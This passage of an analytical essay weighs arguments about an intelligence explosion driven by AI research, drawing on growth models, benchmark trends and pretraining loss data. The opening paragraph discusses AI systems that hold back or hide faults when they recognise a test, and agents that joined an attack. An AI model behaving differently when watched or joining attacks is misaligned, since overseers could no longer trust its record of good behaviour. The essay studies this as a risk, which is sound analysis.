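The early-warning argument fails for faults that are rare, that do serious damage the first time, or that disappear when a model recognises a test. Nobody has shown that a current model is holding back in the way Bostrom describes. But a long record of good behaviour can't rule out such a system, because a system that was holding back would have the same record as a safe one. Developers would need other kinds of evidence, such as the written reasoning that METR and Redwood Research used to work out why the July agents had joined the attack.

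## Whether AI doing AI research would remove the limits

Proponents reply that all these limits belong to today's algorithms, and that AI systems that do AI research will find better ones. People learn from a tiny fraction of the data that language models need, so more efficient algorithms must be possible. On this view, Good's intelligence explosion would be ordinary research done very fast, with each generation of AI systems building a better one.

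Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought describes three stages of AI development in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026). First, developers scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. Next, copies of that AI rapidly improve their own software inside a data centre. Finally, the much better AI learns the jobs of the wider economy. Current methods therefore only have to produce an AI that is good at AI research, rather than produce general autonomous AI directly. This is probably easier, because much of the research is programming and AI companies can study it closely in their own offices.

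Davidson accepts that even the first stage could take a long time. Developers have plenty of code to train on but little data showing good judgment about which experiments to run. Skills learned through RL also still transfer poorly, and unless that changes, developers may have to build separate training tasks for most parts of AI research.

### Why critics expect self-improvement to slow down

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that most of what makes people capable is in their upbringing, tools, books and institutions, so a cleverer brain alone wouldn't be enough to design a still cleverer one. He also pointed out that science already improves its own tools, yet its progress looks roughly linear even though the effort put into it grows exponentially. The first argument is weaker against thousands of AI systems that do research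 and share their results than against one isolated machine. The second is a claim about diminishing returns, which others have since tried to measure.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that it would then improve at an accelerating rate for long, mainly because good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by spending vastly more, because research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, since the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

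Thorstad also disputes the evidence for Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Chalmers noted that Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person couldn't, so a small difference in ability made a large difference in the result. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from a time when easy ideas were still available, and that Turing's computer couldn't design anything.

Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and similar measures. This argument is less convincing, because chess ratings are a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Whether intelligence grows linearly or exponentially likewise depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

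In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will become central to AI research but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He says agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without spoiling anything else. He recalls that AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of models, caused great excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job. He also expects people to keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

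His other objection is that adding agents helps less and less. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the speed-up when $n$ workers can share a fraction $p$ of a job and the rest has to happen in sequence:

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/n}$$

If agents can divide 90% of a research project among themselves, 10,000 of them finish it only about ten times faster than one agent would. If they can divide 99% of it, they finish about 99 times faster. Amdahl's law is therefore a serious obstacle to partial automation, but it matters much less if AI also takes over most of the remaining work, though experiments and training runs would still take time.

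Both critics dispute how fast AI would improve itself, but not whether general autonomous AI is possible. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and Lambert thinks AI could replace most remote workers without an intelligence explosion.

### Whether better researchers outpace harder problems

As AI software improves, further improvements get harder to find, but the AI researchers looking for them also get better or more numerous. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare the two effects in a toy model with fixed hardware. It starts with one AI that writes one paper a month. Two papers make the AI twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two copies. The outcome depends on how many papers each later doubling needs:

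| Doubling | Papers, if each doubling needs 3× the last | Time | Papers, if each needs 1.5× the last | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

In the first case, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, and progress slows to almost nothing. In the second, each takes 25% less time, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months, though physical limits would stop the process before then. Progress gets harder in both cases, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion.

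The general version uses two numbers. Doubling the research effort multiplies the speed of progress by $2^{\lambda}$, and doubling the level of software $S$ makes further progress $2^{\beta}$ times harder. If the software itself supplies the research effort, its growth rate is

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = c\,S^{\lambda-\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last, so progress accelerates when $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. With $\beta = 1$, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last at $r = 1.2$, and 1.15 times as long at $r = 0.8$.

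Eth and Davidson define $r$ as the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. This is the same ratio, but their version in effect fixes $\lambda$, rather than $\beta$, at 1. The formula $2^{1/r-1}$ then gives 0.89 and 1.19 for the two factors. The tipping point is still $r=1$, but the pace on either side of it depends on the actual values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

They collect these estimates of $r$, all but the last from Epoch AI:

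| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in RL | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The estimate for algorithms in general is their typical yearly improvement, 28%, divided by the roughly 7% growth in American programmers and computer science degrees. Image recognition is the closest of these fields to modern AI, and its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both outcomes. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate because the figures omit some kinds of progress, such as better tools around a model and new abilities. Their best guess for AI software is about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

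By the same measure, $r$ has been about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for AI chips, although they think these figures may be somewhat too high. Research productivity fell a great deal, but the cost of computing power still halved five to seven times for each doubling of total research spending, so Moore's law is a poor example for Thorstad's argument.

A stronger objection is that researchers made these gains while computing power was growing quickly. More chips let them run more experiments, and some new algorithms only help large models. Davidson says software progress might be half as fast if the computation used for training stopped growing, which would halve $r$. A best guess of 1 to 4 would become 0.5 to 2, and the estimate for image recognition would fall to 0.7. He concedes that this could very plausibly block an explosion driven by software alone. He classes it as a shortage of computing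 power, not data, so it doesn't contradict his article's title, but progress would still slow.

Even then, progress wouldn't stop. Eth and Davidson calculate that if $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. That is very roughly the pace of recent years, and the improvement would start from AI that could already do all of AI research.

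AI may also help to pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra output funds more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research, along with 5% of work in other sectors, leads to a "singularity" within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads fast enough, but Lambert and Thorstad doubt that it will.

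### Data for AI that has outgrown its teachers

Davidson examines whether a lack of data would stop the explosion. He distinguishes a trained network, which copes badly with unfamiliar fields, from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can train networks to play either game well. Engineers developed the Transformer, the standard design for language models, to process text, but it also works for images and sound. So if AI researchers invent an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do, he expects it to work in fields it wasn't designed for.

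This is a good argument that an efficient algorithm would probably learn a new field once it had data from that field. But AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator of each game and an undisputed score, so it isn't evidence that an algorithm can learn without them.

Davidson expects problems with data to slow the explosion. Developers now improve their data mostly by drawing on skills that people already have, for example by paying experts for demonstrations or having a model rebuild software that people wrote. Once AI is better than those experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one. He thinks this will be harder but possible, because setting and checking a difficult problem is often easier than solving it.

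The second problem is that models have little text to learn from when a technique is new. A model knows the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, not just from the original paper. If AI invents a replacement, the next model will have only what AI has written about it. An AI that matches human researchers on existing techniques could therefore fall behind them on techniques it invented. Davidson calls the resources needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax".

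He argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same amount. In the growth model, this lowers $c$ but does not change $\lambda-\beta$. Suppose $r$ is 1.2, $\beta$ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. An unlimited number of doublings would then take 7.7 months in total. If every step took 50% longer, they would take 11.6 months, and each doubling would still take 0.87 times as long as the last.

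If the handicap grows instead, with the cost of good enough data rising by 15% with each doubling, it cancels the acceleration, because $0.87 \times 1.15 \approx 1$. With a larger $r$, the cost would have to rise faster to cancel it, by 59% per doubling at $r=3$ in Eth and Davidson's version.

Davidson's conclusion follows if the handicap is constant, but it is unclear whether it would be. His assumption is reasonable for the paradigm tax, and perhaps even cautious, since better ways of learning from a few documents should help with every later technique. It is more doubtful for data quality, because checking that new examples are better may get harder as AI moves further beyond human work. Davidson also suspects that much of the measured progress in algorithms came from better data. If people supplied those gains and can't keep doing so, past figures overstate $r$ as well as the speed of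 the first few steps.

As one piece of evidence that the effect is small, he says that data quality in many areas is already close to the best people can produce, and that software progress in those areas plausibly hasn't slowed. He would be surprised if the two problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

### Practice that a data centre can't provide

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) argues that automating AI research wouldn't quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target. In his view, an AI confined to a data centre would improve its scores on tests of skills such as managing a company, but nobody inside could tell whether it had become a better manager.

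Reed argues that current models are good at what developers have let them practise, and he sees little sign that RL on some tasks makes them good at very different ones. Programming is unusual because the code that records the work is also the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of people doing them. Reed compares learning from this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He adds that more efficient learning can't help where there is no data.

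He doesn't expect simulation to fill the gap. Even in programming, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. No one can simulate how customers will respond to a new product if their preferences only become clear when they can buy it. Companies would therefore have to deploy AI throughout the economy and learn from the results.

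Davidson replies that an efficient learner would need very little data. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience in each. Researchers could also test a learning algorithm on unfamiliar fields, for example by developing it on mathematics and code and then measuring how fast it learns a complicated video game or accounting software. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion.

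In reply to a similar proposal, Reed argues that nobody can judge a learning algorithm without a sufficiently varied set of real problems, such as evolution had. But a data centre contains plenty of real software problems, and testing an algorithm on unfamiliar digital tasks would at least show whether it had merely memorised its training set. Such tests can't establish whether fast learning on a screen carries over to running a factory or negotiating a contract, where feedback is slow and people react to what the AI does.

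The practical obstacles may be larger than Davidson's figures imply. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed thinks even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, the first months of recordings wouldn't be usable, and many such delays could add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments, says building them depends on scarce experts and recordings of people at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. But Davidson's argument is about better algorithms than the current ones McIntyre describes.

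Reed still expects superintelligence, but he expects it to arrive later and more publicly, through contact with the real world. If he is right, AI could still become superhuman at software and AI research well before it could run a company.

### How much AI research AI does now

AI companies report that AI already does a large part of their programming. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's statement that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its programming tool, Claude Code. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. These figures measure how much researchers use AI and are only weak evidence of how much it speeds up research.

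*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, since AI may write longer programs for the same job, and research also needs ideas and experiments.

Amdahl's law explains how automation could advance quickly for a while with little visible effect on the pace of research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.33 times as fast. AI's share would have to reach 50% for the pace to double and 90% for it to rise tenfold.

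Tests of AI doing research by itself have had mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on the documents that developers publish with new models, report that the models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Lambert expects agents to do well on work like optimisation, where there is a number to improve.

The evidence on less well-defined work is also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues (2025), which found that AI-generated ideas for AI research are rated highly compared with people's. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in both AI's research judgment and its execution of ideas. That doesn't fit neatly with Lambert's view that judgment is the main thing AI systems lack as researchers.

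Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI's contribution is already large enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without more people or chips. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If each extra point raises research productivity by a fraction $x$, their condition comes to roughly

$$r \times x \times 6.5 > 1,$$

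where 6.5 comes from estimates of how much ability rises as algorithms become more efficient. They calculate that $x$ must be at least 15%, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 1. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that $x$ has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. The left-hand side is then about 0.6, so the feedback isn't yet strong enough, but they see ample evidence that $x$ has been rising.

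This conclusion is very sensitive to $r$. At 9%, any $r$ above about 1.7 would meet the condition, and Eth and Davidson's best guess extends to 4. The two figures aren't quite interchangeable, because Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as part of research effort, while most of the older estimates count only researchers. The figure for $x$ is no more certain. In one survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold increase for Claude Mythos Preview. Two of the co-authors write in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is very loose and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

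Faster progress alone would not prove that an explosion had begun, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that AI can improve quickly without self-amplifying feedback, for instance because researchers have become more productive for other reasons. Such feedback can also begin before anyone sees progress speed up.

An acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing, and AI cuts the computing for one of them to almost nothing. Total efficiency doubles, then stops improving until AI or a person improves the other process. AI may also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other economically valuable work. In that case, progress inside AI companies would accelerate while the shortage of practice data that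 Reed describes continued to limit AI elsewhere.

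## How forecasts of a plateau have fared

If the limits described so far were close, AI progress should already have slowed. Critics have predicted a slowdown since at least 2022, usually without giving a date. The claim about supervised learning implies that pretraining will stop producing much better models. The claim about RL implies that gains will stay limited to fields where results can be scored automatically, or will soon become too expensive. If agents can't learn on the job, they should keep failing at real work however well they do on tests. Some of the figures needed to check these predictions became public only in November 2026.

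### From Marcus's "wall" to GPT-5

Gary Marcus made the best-known plateau forecast in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. He was more cautious in the text than in the title, writing that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He said that models larger than GPT-3 were more fluent, but that scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. When he and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about someone adding a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank the mixture and died. He also pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, where a hand-written symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1.

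If Marcus's essay is read as a forecast that deep learning would soon stop improving at reasoning, it was wrong. But much of the later improvement came from RL and long chains of thought, so Marcus was partly right if he only meant that larger pretrained models wouldn't be enough. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. That claim has no date, and nobody can disprove it until someone builds AGI by scaling and others agree that they have.

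The next forecasts came from inside the industry. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, was a much smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and might not be better at programming. A month later Sutskever told a conference that pretraining "as we know it" would end, because there is only one internet to train on. He also had a commercial reason to say so, since his new company had far less money for computing than its rivals.

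The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, replied in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* that pretraining is only one stage of development, and that companies were still making gains from later stages of training and from letting models like o1 reason for longer. It compared the situation to the car industry when improvements to combustion engines were slowing and the first hybrids were coming onto the market.

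OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers 30 times as much for the text they submitted as it did with GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its developer service that summer. GPT-5 followed in August and was widely considered a disappointment. A fault on launch day sent many questions to a weaker model, and users demanded GPT-4o back. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which made GPT-5 a poor test of scale, but many commentators took the disappointment as confirmation of the plateau.

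### What the scores did next

The main public measures kept rising:

| Measure | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 142.7 (o1, December 2024); 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR's time horizon at 50% success | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023); 3.6 hours (GPT-5) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, on ARC Prize's standard software | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

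Neither Epoch's index nor OpenAI's own version of it suggests a plateau. Epoch's rose by about 11 points a year between o1 and GPT-5, and by about 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

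METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its series can't show whether progress has slowed or sped up since the spring of 2026. A correction in March 2026 also lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the growth in the series.

ARC-AGI-3 is the benchmark most relevant to claims about novelty. It consists of small games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best AI score rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in under six months, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI generally can't cope with unfamiliar games. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* supported its forecast with the GPT models' nearly flat results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series. GPT-5 had scored about 10% on it, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% in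 February 2026. The forecast could still come true, since it doesn't depend on that benchmark.

### Thirteen models on the same code

Benchmarks test finished systems, so they can't show whether pretraining itself has levelled off. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published much better evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Before RL and other later training, OpenAI measures how well each model predicts a fixed set of text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. At a loss of 0.99, predicting the next token is as hard as choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At 0.8, it is as hard as choosing among 2.2.

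*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models over time. The losses are measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that was not part of the models' training data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.8 would take five years at the first rate and between eight and nine months at the second.

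The reports of late 2024 therefore seem to have described a real slowdown, at least at OpenAI, but anyone who concluded that pretraining was exhausted was wrong. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining still works. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and sharp improvement afterwards, which is compatible with Raschka's reading.

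The slow period may also have had a commercial cause. Companies spent much of 2024 and 2025 making models cheap enough to sell widely. The lines show loss against date, not model size, so if a developer chooses smaller models, its loss will fall slowly even if larger ones would still do much better.

Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. For example, newer models may have trained on more code that resembles OpenAI's, or the test set may contain code written by earlier OpenAI models, which their successors might predict easily. Other companies would have to publish similar figures on different text to settle this.

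OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The figures are therefore not evidence that returns to computation have stopped diminishing. A company can get steady improvement by spending exponentially more, as critics who predict slower progress rather than a halt would expect.

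A flatter curve in future would not prove those critics right either. Nobody knows the floor for this dataset. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small reduction brings a larger increase in ability. The slowdown follows from having a floor, but the larger increases in ability are a conjecture. People who accept that conjecture in advance could explain away any levelling of the loss, so they would need some other sign that ability had stopped growing.

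### The forecasts about reinforcement learning

Ord made the most precise forecast about RL. In his first version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, dated 20 October 2025, he expected that ten times more RL might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. A month later, he allowed for one or two jumps before costs became prohibitive. He estimated that using a million times the computation for Grok 4 would require replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres and would use five years of the world's electricity.

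He didn't define a jump. If the 7.3 index points between o1 and GPT-5 count as one, the 17 points gained since then make slightly more than two, so the field has made all the jumps he allowed for without visibly slowing. But outsiders don't know how much RL went into the newer models, so cheap RL scaling may have ended as he predicted while better pretraining kept the scores rising.

His broader conclusion has held up less well. He thought developers might be losing the ability to turn computation into intelligence, because pretraining had already stalled and RL was about to. About three months after his second version, pretraining was no longer stalled at OpenAI.

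Ord also expected running models to account for more of the cost, and that forecast has held up better. According to the ixbt.com report, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. But much of that growth comes from running more agents for longer rather than from each answer costing more.

*A Bear Case*, a forum post from early 2025, turned the narrowness claim into a prediction that RL on language models would not generalise in a meaningful way beyond fields where results are easy to verify. It predicted that RL would make models reliable in some fixed environments, but that they would fail outside them. The biggest successes since then don't contradict this. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove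 the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A machine can in principle check such a proof. ARC-AGI-3 counts against the claim about fixed environments, since every game is new to the player, but games also have clear goals. The prediction has held up better than the other forecasts partly because people have measured so little in fields without clear goals.

### What the measures can't show

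Epoch's index, METR's horizons and ARC-AGI-3 all test pretraining, RL, long reasoning and the surrounding software together, so a critic of one learning method can almost always credit a gain to something else. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model was the same, so the whole difference came from the software.

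It is also unclear how much of a gain comes from practice on similar tasks. Keeping the test games private stops developers from training on them, but once the format is public, anyone can build hundreds of games in the same style. A rising score may show only that developers have trained the model for one more kind of task, not that it could handle a new kind.

The largest doubt is whether benchmark scores reflect the ability to do autonomous work. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* notes that METR's tasks are well defined and easy to score, unlike most projects. Real tasks also come with more context. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster.

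In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam compared the benchmarks with data from inside AI companies and read OpenAI's first figures on real research tasks as showing a flat time horizon. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), used a longer data series and a revised method, and its results complicate that reading. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help doubled for work that would take a person two to four hours and nearly tripled for work of four to eight hours.

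In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam responded by looking at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He puts it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and Epoch's index are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long. He says the length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks suggest.

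Both descriptions can be right. METR estimates horizons by assuming that the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount each time the length of a task doubles:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Fitting this to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with the middle of each range as the length, gives the last two rows here:

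| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length completed half the time | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Length completed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon barely moved. The agents got much better at long tasks but still failed too often at short ones. The last row is an extrapolation far below two hours, so its close match with Naam's figure may be luck. The calculation still shows how much the choice of success rate can affect whether progress seems to have plateaued. For autonomous work, the higher rate matters more when nobody checks the result, while the lower rate matters more when checking is quick.

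OpenAI warns that part of the improvement in its data may come from changes in which tasks researchers give its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Those changes could also hide progress, if researchers give better agents harder work. Success rates also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

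A model can also become more intelligent without becoming more useful. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was smarter than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he kept using an older rival model for most things. This is one user's opinion, but a falling loss can't reveal this kind of result.

### The optimists' record

Forecasters who expected rapid progress have missed dates too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. In 2022 Marcus pointed out that it had not replaced a single radiologist. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic said that AI wrote just over 80% of the company's own merged code,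 and few companies use AI so heavily. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents did go on sale in 2025, but the shop that Claude ran at a loss fairly illustrates how unready they were to work alone.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made predictions specific enough for its authors to grade. In early 2026 they found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers by March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until early 2028. This is a moderate error for a forecast of such rapid change. Naam is harsher, calculating that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by more than a hundredfold. But the scenario's authors based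 their figures on METR's benchmark and had warned that real work might be harder.

OpenAI did meet one of its dates, by its own account. It had promised an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had one, able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. This definition allows for human direction, however, and two months later OpenAI's agents still completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. OpenAI also cautioned in the announcement that research as a whole would probably speed up less than the figures for code and experiments suggest.

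Predicted dates for autonomous agents have generally been too early, while forecasts of a plateau in test scores have been more clearly wrong. The two mistakes may share a cause, since both sides tended to treat benchmarks as a guide to real work. Optimists therefore expected useful agents too soon, and critics who saw agents struggle expected scores to stall.

### What experts expect

New claims of a plateau keep appearing. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, Stanford University's long-running AI100 study reported in November 2026 that scaling is hitting limits. OpenAI published its loss figures twelve days later. Genewein and colleagues think that progress might continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but that the current paradigm might equally reach its natural limits by then.

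The most quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which published it in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This shows that doubt about current methods is common among researchers, but the question gave no date, and respondents may have disagreed about what counted as a current approach. A respondent who took the phrase to mean larger versions of GPT-4 could have answered with the majority and still expected RL on long chains of thought to succeed.

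The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a more exact question in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Together, the experts' answers imply a roughly 40% chance that it happens by 2050.

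General autonomous AI as defined here could come considerably earlier, because it only has to handle most fields of work, not beat the top tenth of professionals in all of them. The institute also found that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a weaker reason to expect earlier dates than it seems, because the experts' forecasts about occupations may still be right even if their forecasts about benchmarks were wrong.
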